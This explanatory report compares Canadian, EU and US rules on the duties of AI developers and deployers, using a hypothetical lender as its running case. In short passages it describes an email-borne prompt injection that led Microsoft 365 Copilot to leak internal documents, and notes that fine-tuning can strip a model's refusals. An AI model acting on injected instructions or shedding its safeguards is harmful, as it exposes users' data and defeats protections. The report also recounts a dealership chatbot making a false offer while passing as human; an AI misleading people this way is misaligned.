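# The duties of AI deployers and model developers under voluntary codes and binding law

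## Developers, deployers and the rules written for them

An AI deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations, products or services. A shop with a chatbot on its website is a deployer, and so is an employer that sorts job applications with software. An AI developer is an organisation that designs or trains an AI model, or builds an AI system on top of one. Developers that train the underlying model are called model developers. There are few of them because training a large model is expensive, and most deployers buy or rent models from them.

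Since 2023 governments have issued rules and recommendations for developers and deployers, with different duties for each. The main texts are Canada's voluntary code of conduct for generative AI (software that produces text, images and other content), the European Union's AI Act and the codes attached to it, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

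Deployers far outnumber developers, and their number is growing fast. Statistics Canada found that 19.2% of Canadian companies had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the year to the second quarter of 2026, up from 12.2% a year earlier. Presumably very few of those companies have trained a large model. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, cites the 19.2% figure in a 2026 consultation paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*.

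### The layers of an AI product

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well on a body of data. The model developer chooses the data, runs the training and tests the result. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and customers send it requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Those customers don't have access to the weights. Some developers publish their weights instead, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model.

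Publishing a model's weights does not reveal its training data. ISED reports that developers rarely disclose their training datasets in detail, and the industry has no widely adopted standard for documenting where the data came from. A deployer that wants to know whether a model was trained on skewed lending records has to ask the developer, and may get no useful answer.

To turn a model into a product, someone has to build a system around it. The system includes an interface and written instructions that accompany every request, and it may include documents to search and tools that let it look up an account or send an email. The builder, which may be the model developer, a software vendor or the deployer, controls all of these parts, and its choices can make products built on similar models differ widely in their outputs and risks. But if another company hosts the model, the builder can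 only shape what goes into it and filter what comes out. It cannot correct the model itself, and the same instructions may produce different answers if the host switches to a newer version.

Connected tools add risks that neither layer has alone. In January 2025 security researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant with access to a company's documents. An attacker could send an email that caused Copilot to fetch internal documents and pass them on, without anyone clicking a link. The researchers told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw before it became public in June 2025. A company using Copilot could restrict which files the assistant could access, but only Microsoft could fix the flaw itself.

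The firm that deploys an AI system decides who may use it and for what, and what its staff do with the outputs. It also has the best view of the results, such as conversations, complaints and refused loans. ISED's *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems*, written for such firms, acknowledges that they cannot fix every problem in the model or control everything end users do. But it says they are well placed to deal with risks from system design and day-to-day operation, because they are close to the context of use. A firm that buys a finished tool can change less than one that configured its own, because the vendor has already set the instructions and connections.

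The last group is the people affected by the system. Some type into it, while others, such as a loan applicant assessed by a scoring tool, may never touch it. They usually see the least of how it works and can change almost nothing. ISED describes a Toronto man who tried to sell his car back to a dealership in May 2026. A chatbot called Quinn offered him $27,162.79 by text message, told him the dealership would consider his counteroffer of $28,500, and booked a meeting. A sales consultant then phoned to explain that Quinn was a chatbot, that it had made the offer in error, and that the dealership would pay $20,000 at most. The dealership honoured the original offer only after he went to the media. It could have labelled the chatbot or barred it from naming prices, but the customer had no control over either and no way of telling that he was not dealing with a person.

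*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this arrangement that no single participant has a complete picture of how the whole works. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how the models will eventually be used, and the firms further along the supply chain that know the uses may never hear of the weaknesses. Suppliers may withhold information for reasons of commercial confidentiality, or may not realise they have created a risk. Some risks arise only when components from different suppliers interact, so nobody could have reported them beforehand. Reed and colleagues infer that a regulator who puts every duty on one party will hold it liable for things it can neither know nor control.

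Reed and colleagues offer legal reasoning rather than measurement. Microsoft funded the project behind their work, and as a seller of hosted models it has an interest in spreading responsibility along the supply chain. Still, they would keep primary responsibility with the regulated firm that uses the AI and add duties for its suppliers, which is an inconvenient conclusion for a supplier. They are also right, regardless of who funded the work, that a deployer's safety work depends partly on information that only a developer has.

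### Several names for the same roles

The texts use different terms, and the same term can refer to different firms. Canada's code, ISED's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023), divides organisations by activity. Its footnotes define development to include choosing methods, collecting and processing datasets, building models and testing. Managing a system's operations includes putting it into operation, controlling its parameters and access, and monitoring it. A "manager" is therefore roughly a deployer, and one organisation can be both developer and manager. By 2026, ISED had switched to "deployer" in its consultation paper.

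The EU AI Act gives most weight to whose name is on the system. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether for money or free. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own systems. A deployer is anyone using an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A "downstream provider" is the provider of a system that integrates a model, whether the model is its own or another company's.

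NIST's framework groups "AI actors" by task rather than dividing firms into developers and deployers. The term, which NIST takes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, covers everyone with an active part in a system's life, including those who deploy or operate it. *Appendix A*, for example, counts data scientists, domain experts and socio-cultural analysts among those who do design work. A single deployer may employ several kinds of actor, and NIST recommends that the people who build and use a model be separate from those who verify it.

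Academic writers also use these terms differently. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the intermediary that adapts a model for a particular use, and "user" for the firm that the EU calls a deployer. A reader who misses their footnote on this could assign a bank's duties to its software supplier.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) identifies one more role, the downstream developer, which modifies a model that another organisation trained. It may do so by fine-tuning (further training on new data), by scaffolding (building software around the model) or by other means. The definition excludes firms that use a model as it is. The distinction matters because modification can undo safety work. For example, a downstream developer may be able to override a model's training to refuse requests for help in acquiring chemical weapons. It is less clear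 where scaffolding starts. A firm that gives a hosted model instructions and a few connected tools has not changed the model's weights, but it is not using the model exactly as supplied either.

| Text | Who trains the model or builds the system | Who puts the system to work |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's code, from ISED | Developer | Manager |
| 2026 consultation paper, from ISED | Developer | Deployer |
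| EU AI Act | Provider; downstream provider where the system integrates a model | Deployer |
| NIST framework | AI actors with design and development tasks | AI actors with deployment and operation tasks |
| Reed and colleagues | Developer (trains the model); deployer (adapts it) | User |

### Four kinds of instrument

The instruments that use these words also differ in legal force. Canada's is a voluntary code, not backed by any AI law. The government launched it on 27 September 2023, with immediate effect (*Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI*, 2023). Organisations sign it to show that they develop or manage generative AI responsibly. Officials meant it to be temporary. ISED's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* describes it as a bridge to regulations under the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act,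 and the code's original text describes its measures as coming "in advance of binding regulation" under that Act.

The regulations never came because the bill containing the Act died when Parliament was prorogued (its session formally ended) ahead of the 2025 federal election, as the law firm MLT Aikins recounts in *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*. The code's current text (ISED, 2023) no longer mentions the Act. The number of signatories has grown from 14 in early November 2023 to 46, and they include a bank, a payment network and Quebec's regulator of real estate brokers as well as the model developer Cohere. In its 2026 paper, ISED calls the code "voluntary and not enforceable". Existing privacy, competition and consumer law binds signatories and non-signatories alike.

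The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is also voluntary, but it gives providers of general-purpose AI models one way to show that they meet their legal duties under the AI Act. A recital, or explanatory clause, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". They do not create a presumption of conformity, under which authorities presume that a firm following an official standard has met the law. Providers may still rely on a code that the European Commission has assessed as adequate. Those that refuse to sign have the same duties and must demonstrate compliance some other way. The code contains no commitments for ordinary deployers to sign, although a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content has a part for deployers.

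The AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the only binding law of the four. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Firms must comply whether or not they agree to it, and there are penalties for breaches. Its strictest rules for deployers cover systems it classes as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring or hiring. The European Union postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, citing late technical standards and national authorities not yet in place. As of December 2026, deployers have about a year to prepare.

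NIST's risk-management framework is a method for finding and handling risks. The US Congress asked for it in a 2020 statute, but NIST designed it as a voluntary resource for organisations of any size in any sector. It has no signatories, and NIST does not check how firms use it. A firm can adopt all or part of it, or cite it in a contract. The agency is now revising version 1.0.

These instruments can apply to one firm at the same time. ISED lists both the NIST framework and the EU's general-purpose code as resources for managers who want to implement the Canadian code.

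### Two questions and an invented lender

A firm that uses a hosted model trained by another company cannot retrain it or inspect the training data. To reduce risk, the firm can choose what to buy, demand information from the developer, write the model's instructions, restrict its tools, test it, monitor it and switch it off. How much protection these measures provide depends on the system and on how much the developer tells the firm.

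The other question is whether signing a code changes what the firm does. The 46 signatories may have changed their practices, may already have been careful and found the commitments easy to accept, or may have signed and carried on as before. A list of names doesn't show which of these happened.

A hypothetical mid-sized Canadian lender has customers in Canada and the EU. Its customer-service assistant, which it configured itself on another company's hosted model, handles 40,000 conversations a month. The lender also uses a credit-scoring tool bought from a vendor.

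The lender writes the assistant's instructions, picks its connected tools and can read its conversations, but cannot see the training data or alter the weights. An error in one conversation in a thousand would reach about 40 customers every month, too few for staff to notice by chance but enough to do real harm if the error concerned repayment terms. The lender has less control over the design of the scoring tool, since the vendor built it, but each mistake may be more serious because a wrong score can lead to an applicant being refused a loan.

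Under Canada's code, the lender is a manager of the assistant. The scoring tool probably falls outside the code, which ISED wrote for generative systems with general-purpose capabilities. Under the EU AI Act, the lender is a deployer of the scoring tool and may well count as the assistant's provider, since it built the assistant and runs it under its own name.

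## How a firm works out which role it holds

The hypothetical Canadian lender holds different roles for its two AI tools, and any firm with several systems should expect the same. Under both Canada's code and the EU AI Act, a firm's role depends on what it does with a particular system. The firm therefore needs to list every system it uses, then find out who built each one, whose name it runs under, what the supplier says it is for, and what the firm has changed. Firms using NIST's framework can skip this step because the framework doesn't divide firms into roles.

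A firm can usually work out its role quickly under Canada's voluntary code. If it runs a generative AI system, it is a manager, and it may also be a developer. Misjudging its role breaks no AI law. Working out a role under the EU AI Act takes longer, and a mistake can lead to penalties.

### Provider, deployer or both

A firm outside the EU first has to check whether the Act applies to it. As amended, Article 2 covers providers that place a system on the EU market or put it into service there, wherever they are based. It also covers deployers located in the EU, and providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU (amended text reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A Canadian firm with European customers can easily meet that last condition.

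Under Article 3, a firm is a provider only if it both developed the system, or had it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. "Putting into service" includes a firm's own use of the system in the EU. A company that builds a tool for its own staff can therefore be a provider without selling anything.

A firm that builds an AI system and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarising the Commission's 2026 transparency guidelines, gives the example of an organisation that develops a generative system in-house and uses it to make deepfakes.

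The firm also needs to know each system's "intended purpose", which largely decides whether the system is high-risk. Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's own examples promote it.

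### Three events that turn a deployer into a provider

A firm's role can change. Article 25(1) of the EU AI Act lists three events after which a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system (European Commission, *Article 25*).

The simplest of the three events that make a firm the provider is putting its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. In that case, the parties may agree by contract to divide the obligations differently. Only the branding clause allows this, so a firm shouldn't assume that a contract will protect it after the other two events.

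Another is a substantial modification that leaves the system high-risk. Under Article 3, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the process of showing that a system meets the high-risk requirements) and it either affects compliance or alters the purpose that the provider assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its human resources department then uses the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment did not anticipate them.

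Smaller changes are harder to judge. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings. Any of these could change the risks, even if the code stays the same. Whether they also change the retailer's role depends heavily on what the vendor planned for, so a deployer that doesn't know has to ask. The vendor can write its original assessment broadly or narrowly, and that choice affects who pays for reassessment later.

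The third event is a change of purpose that makes a system high-risk, which can happen without any technical change. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool that sends it CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system because of the use it has chosen.

The company's role is less clear if it gives all its staff a general assistant, and some people in HR use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates while still ranking them by hand. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that gave support or input to the series containing the paper, and they would presumably prefer a high threshold. But the worry is reasonable, because a firm can't easily foresee everything its staff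 will ask a general assistant to do.

Under the Commission's strict view of vague descriptions, a supplier's loose marketing may already have made its system high-risk. In that case, the customer hasn't turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one, and the supplier may remain the provider. Relying on this reading would be unwise, because the draft guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also said in the draft that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), expected these in the second or third quarter of 2026. It also advised that a firm may become a provider by configuring or fine-tuning a general-purpose model for a listed high-risk use.

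### When changing a model makes a firm its provider

The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models. A firm that builds a system on someone else's model may be the system's provider while the original developer remains the model's provider. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models.

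Because such a difference is hard to measure, the Commission uses compute as an indicator, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. The firm becomes a model provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model. The test is relative because training compute is typically proportional to the number of the model's weights multiplied by the number of training examples, so training a large model on the same data takes more compute than training a small one.

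Some developers don't publish their training compute. If a firm doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

Suppose the lender fine-tunes its assistant's model on a year of conversations, which is 480,000 at 40,000 a month. If each contains about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the training passes over the data three times, the model processes 1.44 billion tokens. If the original developer trained the model on 10 trillion tokens using 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the fine-tuning uses roughly 0.014% of that compute, or 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP. The lender's run would have to be about 2,300 times larger to reach the threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

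If the developer kept its compute secret and the model had no systemic risk, the lender would use the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The lender would still be well below it, at about 1.3%. But the fallback is thirty times lower than the real threshold for this model. A firm that used 10^23 FLOP on a modification would exceed the fallback with only a thirtieth of the original compute, so a firm planning a large modification has good reason to ask the developer for the original compute figure.

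The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that firms modifying a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A firm that fine-tunes through the developer's API may not count as the one making the modification. The 2025 guidelines call for case-by-case assessment of that question and suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor.

A firm can also become a model's provider without modifying it. The European Commission considers a customer the provider if the original developer has clearly excluded distribution and use of its model in the EU, and the customer obtains the model elsewhere and builds it into a system for the EU market. A Canadian lender buying access from a North American developer should check the contract for such an exclusion.

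### The argument over downstream developers

The compute test is easy to apply, but it measures the size of a modification rather than its effect. Williams and colleagues point out that a downstream developer can add risk by making a model more capable, including by giving it tools, or by undoing its safeguards. Either can happen by accident. They cite a 2023 paper in which Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when the people doing it don't intend to. Building software around a model may involve no training, so the test would not count it.

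Williams and colleagues explain why regulators struggle to deal with those who modify another developer's model. There are many of these modifiers around the world, from individuals to large corporations, and their number is likely to grow. No single set of rules would suit them all. A modifier may know too little about the underlying model to find the risks it has introduced, while the original developer can't predict every modification.

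Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, for instance by requiring some of them to test modified models for new dangerous capabilities and to report incidents. They could instead require the original developers to build in safeguards and limit what customers may modify. That would keep the number of regulated firms small, but some risks would remain, the regulator might be unable to intervene when the safeguards failed, and cautious developers might block harmless changes. A lighter approach is to issue voluntary guidance or clarify how existing law on compensation for harm applies.

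The case against direct regulation is that it might not work, would bring a great many firms under supervision, would burden small firms most, and might discourage useful adaptations that the original developers lack the staff and expertise to make. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson similarly said that firms making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened" with all the obligations. Williams and colleagues favour voluntary guidance now and, when governments regulate the original developers, requirements to reduce the risks of modification. They would regulate downstream developers only where those developers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

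This seems right for a firm like the lender. Its model stays on another company's computers, and that company can screen or refuse fine-tuning requests. The argument is weaker for published weights, because the original developer can no longer control what people do with them. Someone could download a capable model and remove its refusals with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still find a significant change in systemic risk, since the threshold is only indicative, but it would first have to learn about the modification.

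### The lender's two systems

| System | Canada's code | EU AI Act | What could change the EU position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service assistant, built on a hosted model | Manager | Probably provider of the system, and also its deployer | Using it to assess loan applicants, which would probably make it high-risk |
| Credit-scoring tool, bought from a vendor | Probably outside the code | Deployer | Rebranding it, or making a change that the vendor did not plan for |

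Official guidance cautiously supports the EU reading of the assistant. The European Commission writes that a firm which integrates another company's model into a system, and puts that system on the EU market or into service there, "may be the provider of the system". The lender fits that description. Its location doesn't exempt it, since the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that providers can be established outside the EU. The lender might argue that it uses the assistant in Canada and so hasn't put it into service "in the Union", but that argument looks weak when European customers are typing into the assistant.

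The roles are simpler for the scoring tool. The vendor developed it and sells it under its own name, so the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring for loans as a high-risk use. If the lender then fed the assistant's conversations into the tool as new evidence about applicants, and the vendor's assessment hadn't covered such data, the lender could become the provider of a high-risk system. It is unclear whether changing the approval cut-off in the vendor's settings would have the same effect, as with the retailer's shortlist.

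### How firms get their role wrong

A firm's classification of a system can be correct at launch and wrong a year later. The lender might connect its assistant to account records to answer questions about payments. Customers then start asking whether they would qualify for a larger loan, and the assistant begins to give estimates. If staff come to rely on these estimates, the lender has arguably built and is running a credit-assessment system without anyone having decided to do so.

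AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make such drift more likely. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026) argue that the Act assumes fairly stable systems and clearly separated roles, and that both assumptions become fragile when a system can act and adapt by itself. Schnurr doubts that Article 25's purpose test suits a system that drifts into a high-risk use that no one chose.

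Mistakes can also start with the provider, which decides whether its own system is high-risk. National market surveillance authorities supervise that decision. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons says the decision can also affect firms that later modify or rebrand the system. If the provider wrongly classifies its tool as low-risk, a customer that relies on the provider's paperwork will make the same mistake.

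Firms classify their own systems, so an error may go unnoticed until an authority asks questions or someone complains. But Paul, Weiss notes that if a provider claims a system in a listed high-risk area poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, the provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

The lender would be more likely to catch its error if it read a sample of the assistant's conversations, or rechecked its role whenever someone added a data source, a tool or a new group of users. A firm that is still unsure can ask the Commission's AI Act Service Desk or its national authority.

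## What Canada's voluntary code asks of each

The hypothetical lender offers its assistant to any customer, so under Canada's code it manages a generative system available to the public. If it signs, its commitments appear in a table at the end of the code, where ISED (2023) lists 18 measures under six principles. The table marks which measures apply to developers and which to managers, first for all advanced generative systems and then for those available to the public.

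Under Canada's voluntary code, a developer of any advanced generative system has 12 measures to carry out, and a manager has 5. If the system is available for public use, the developer has 16 and the manager has 6. A firm that both develops and manages such a system takes on all 18 measures.

ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing that helped the minister answer questions in Parliament, gives the reasoning behind the split. Developers check for harmful effects before they release each new version, and managers watch for misuse once the system is running. When something goes wrong, the firm that can fix it should do so.

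| Principle | Measure | Developers | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Run a risk management framework, with policies, procedures and staff training | All systems | All systems |
| Accountability | Share risk information and good practice with firms in complementary roles | All systems | All systems |
| Accountability | Use several lines of defence, including outside audits before release | Public systems | No |
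| Safety | Assess reasonably foreseeable harms, including from misuse | All systems | All systems |
| Safety | Take proportionate steps to reduce the risk of harm | All systems | No |
| Safety | Give downstream developers and managers guidance on appropriate use | All systems | No |
| Fairness and equity | Assess and curate training datasets | All systems | No |
| Fairness and equity | Test for biased output before release and reduce it | All systems | No |
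| Transparency | Publish the system's capabilities and limitations | Public systems | No |
| Transparency | Offer a free and reliable way to detect the system's output | Public systems | No |
| Transparency | Describe the types of training data and the steps taken against risks | Public systems | No |
| Transparency | Clearly identify as AI any system that people could mistake for a human | No | All systems |
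| Human oversight and monitoring | Monitor for harmful uses and effects, then inform the developer or restrict use | No | All systems |
| Human oversight and monitoring | Keep a database of reported incidents and provide updates | All systems | No |
| Validity and robustness | Test across many tasks and contexts before deployment | All systems | No |
| Validity and robustness | Attack the system deliberately to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | All systems | No |
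| Validity and robustness | Assess cyber-security risk and reduce it | All systems | Public systems |
| Validity and robustness | Benchmark the model against recognised standards | All systems | No |

The lender would have six measures to follow, four of which also apply to the developer. It must run a risk management framework, exchange information on risk with firms in complementary roles, and assess foreseeable harms. Because its assistant is public, it must also address cyber-security risks, including data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupt data for a system to learn from.

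The other two measures apply only to managers. The lender must make clear that its assistant is an AI system if customers could take it for a person. Once the assistant is running, the lender must watch for harm and, if it finds any, tell the developer or restrict use. The identification measure exactly fits the case of Quinn, the Toronto dealership's chatbot, but no car dealership is on the list of signatories.

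The measures leave signatories a lot of discretion. ISED asks for a framework "proportionate to the nature and risk profile of activities" and sets no numerical thresholds or deadlines. No measure obliges a signatory to report to the government. A firm that wrote a two-page policy and a firm that hired a risk team could both claim in good faith to have complied. Whatever their role, signatories also make some general promises that seem hard to check, such as contributing to standards and prioritising human rights, accessibility and environmental sustainability.

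### Oddities in the split

The code gives developers two fairness measures, both for work that mostly happens before release, and gives managers none. But a system can treat groups differently only once people are using it, and by then the manager has the evidence. Suppose the lender's assistant gives wrong repayment dates twice as often in French as in English. The model's developer tested it on general tasks and will probably never see the problem, while the lender has every conversation and complaint.

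The table also falls short of the code's own aims. In the list of outcomes before it, ISED expects firms to assess and address fairness "at different phases of development and deployment", but the table gives managers no explicit fairness measure. Managers must assess foreseeable harms, which a careful manager would take to include discrimination, but a careless one could leave fairness out and still claim to have carried out every measure on the list.

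The measure on reducing the risk of harm applies only to developers. Read literally, the code commits managers to looking for foreseeable harms before launch but not to doing anything about them at that stage. Their duty to act comes from the monitoring measure, under which they apply usage controls "as needed to mitigate harm". So the lender commits to restricting its assistant after customers have received wrong answers, but doesn't strictly commit to preventing it from discussing repayment terms from the start. This looks like a drafting slip, since ISED's list of outcomes has firms put mitigations in place before deployment.

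The code probably gives the incident database to developers because it complements the monitoring that managers do. ISED's FAQ on the code describes the two measures as working together. The manager watches for incidents, such as a system giving inaccurate health advice, and adjusts its own safeguards where it can. If the problem needs the developer's help, the manager reports it, and the developer records the report and updates the system. One developer may supply thousands of managers, so a fault that looks like an isolated incident to each of them may show up as a pattern in the developer's records.

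A manager need not keep its own records, though, so incidents it never passes on may leave no trace. It also has a reason not to pass them on. ISED acknowledged in its 2026 consultation paper that reporting an incident can create a record that exposes a firm to legal liability or damages its reputation. It pointed to aviation, where a voluntary, confidential reporting scheme shields participants from most liability and gives the industry shared safety data in return, but the code offers signatories no such protection.

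The code's cyber-security measure applies to managers only if their systems are open to the public. The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw affected an assistant that companies provide to their own staff. A firm running Copilot internally would therefore have had no security measure to follow, although an internal assistant often has access to more confidential material than a public one. Microsoft isn't a signatory, so it hadn't committed to the matching measure for developers either.

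More than six measures may also apply to the lender. In its guide for managers, ISED notes that a single system can have several developers. The lender arguably developed a system when it chose its assistant's instructions and tools. If so, it would also have to test for bias, red-team the assistant and publish its limitations. That would be sensible, because nobody else can test the assistant in the form customers will use. The lender would have nothing to do under the measure on curating training data.

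### What the guide for managers adds

ISED's 2025 guide for managers turns the six manager measures into 40 suggested steps and adds seven for buying a system. ISED says that managers "may consider" these steps and that the guide is not a checklist, so a signatory can skip some of them without breaking its commitments.

Several of the steps fill gaps in the table. ISED suggests that managers monitor how a system performs across demographic groups and ask vendors for the results of bias tests on diverse populations. It also suggests keeping documentation, including incident reports, in one place, which gives managers a record of their own. The risk framework should explain how the manager or others in the supply chain are reducing each risk. Managers should also consider testing their systems under difficult conditions and again after significant updates, although the table assigns them no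 testing measure.

The guide also covers matters that the code never mentions. ISED advises managers to decide in advance when they would switch a system off and how they would retire it safely, to track versions, and to assess the effect of each change. It asks them to consider whether a chatbot should use personal pronouns or claim to have emotions.

The code covers advanced generative AI, but ISED says firms can use its guide for many kinds of AI system, including non-generative ones. One of its examples of a manager is an employer that uses AI to sort résumés. The lender could therefore apply the guide to its credit-scoring tool. This may be the guide's main benefit for such a firm, since the code probably doesn't cover the tool.

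For problems that managers can't fix themselves, such as faults in the model, ISED advises them to work with the other firms in the chain and to ask vendors for training data sources, performance figures and known limitations. Vendors may not provide these. A bank can make disclosure a condition of a large contract, but a 20-person company paying by credit card has to accept the terms on offer.

Some of the advice would also be expensive for a small firm to follow. CIBC, the only bank that signed the code, could reasonably form a procurement committee of technical, legal, ethical and business staff, but a firm with one IT manager would have to treat most of the 40 steps as background reading. ISED does tell firms to act in proportion to their risks.

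### Who has signed

ISED's web page listed 46 signatories in June 2026. ISED's 2024 briefing mentioned more than 30, and the AI Governance Tracker, an anonymous website, gave 51 for March 2025. Either the tracker's figure was wrong or some organisations have since left the list. ISED's page doesn't show which, because it gives names without dates.

The page doesn't show whether each organisation signed as a developer, a manager or both, but sorting them by main business gives a rough idea.

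| Main business | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Training generative models | Cohere, IBM, Resemble AI | 3 |
| Selling software or AI products | Ada, AlayaCare, AltaML, BlackBerry, BlueDot, Clir, Coveo, Dayforce, Dimonoff, Geotab, kama.ai, OpenText, PaymentEvolution, Protexxa, Salesforce, SAP Canada, Workday | 17 |
| IT services, consulting and data work | Appen, CGI, Cofomo, Jolera, Kyndryl, Levio, TELUS Digital | 7 |
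| Hardware | Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Lenovo, Ranovus | 4 |
| Other services, with AI as a tool | Alloprof, CIBC, CNIB, Interac, Mastercard, Nuvei, OACIQ, TELUS | 8 |
| Research institutes, associations and support bodies | Amii, Council of Canadian Innovators, MaRS, Mila, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute, Scale AI, Vector Institute | 7 |

The boundaries between these groups are blurry. IBM does far more than train models, and Salesforce has trained some of its own. But only about eight signatories are deployers in the plainest sense, organizations that mainly do something other than build or sell AI and use AI in that work. They include a bank, payment companies, a tutoring service and a charity for blind people. The largest group sells software to other firms, and its members probably act as developers for their customers and as managers of the products they run themselves.

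Most large model developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, have not signed the code. In its FAQ, ISED gave ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as good examples of the systems that the code's measures should cover, but none of the four companies behind them has signed.

This matters for managers because half of the arrangement depends on developers. Suppose the lender signs and builds its assistant on a model from one of the absent companies. The lender has promised to report problems to that company, but the company hasn't promised under this code to log the report, update the model or supply guidance on appropriate use. It may still do so for commercial reasons or because another country's rules require it, but the lender would have to secure that in its contract. If Cohere, a signatory, supplied the model, both companies would have made their commitments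 under the code.

### Criticism of the text

The most detailed early criticism came from Baldridge and Sandhu (2023), policy researchers at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. Their paper, *Uncovering gaps in Canada's Voluntary Code of Conduct for generative AI*, compared the final code with the draft that ISED had released for consultation that summer. They considered the most significant change to be the loss of specific requirements for meaningful explanation and human oversight. The draft had asked firms to explain how they had developed their systems and to provide human oversight of them in deployment and operation.

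Their list of deleted measures overstates the cuts. For example, it includes policies, procedures and training that clarify roles, but the final risk management measure still asks for these so that staff know their duties. Likewise, ISED merged two draft measures on identifying misuse into the broader assessment of foreseeable harms. ISED did drop human oversight, though. The code still has a heading called "Human Oversight and Monitoring", but neither measure under it requires a person to oversee anything. ISED partly made up for this in the 2025 guide, where it says managers are best placed to keep a human in the loop.

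Baldridge and Sandhu also identified omissions in both versions. The code gives people no way to opt out of AI systems they encounter and defines no procedure for redress if those systems harm them. It sets no standard for data quality and does not address copyright in training data. It does not require large companies to help small ones comply. Testing and auditing mostly stay with the firms that build and run the systems, which the two researchers feared could lead to regulatory capture (rules that end up serving the industry they govern).

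The points about opting out and redress concern deployers most, since only the firm running a system can let a customer deal with a human instead or put a mistake right. Labelling Quinn as a chatbot would have warned the Toronto seller but given him no way to hold the dealership to its offer. The feedback channels suggested in the guide don't close this gap, because they let people complain without entitling them to anything.

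Officials defended the code as a step towards binding law. Mark Schaan of ISED told the House of Commons industry committee that "the code is not regulation and the code will not be regulation", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He argued that companies that started assessing and reducing their risks early would be well prepared when regulation came. He also said that the firms expected to sign had been central to shaping the code, along with a broad group of academics and civil society organisations. That may help explain why the code is so flexible.

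That was a fair answer at the time. Baldridge and Sandhu themselves expected the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act to become law in early 2024, which would have made the code's gaps temporary. The bill containing the Act never passed, so the gaps remain.

### The June 2026 strategy

The government hasn't tried to revive the Act. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, released on 4 June 2026, contains no general AI law. The law firm Fasken (*Canada's National AI Strategy*, 2026) takes this as a sign that no such law will return in the near term, and expects obligations to arrive piece by piece through privacy law, online safety law, standards, certification and procurement rules.

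The strategy is mainly about adoption. The government wants 60% of Canadian businesses to use AI by 2034, up from what it says is 12% now. If it comes close to that target, hundreds of thousands of firms will become deployers, and for most of them the main federal guidance on AI will be a voluntary code and a guide that few of them have heard of.

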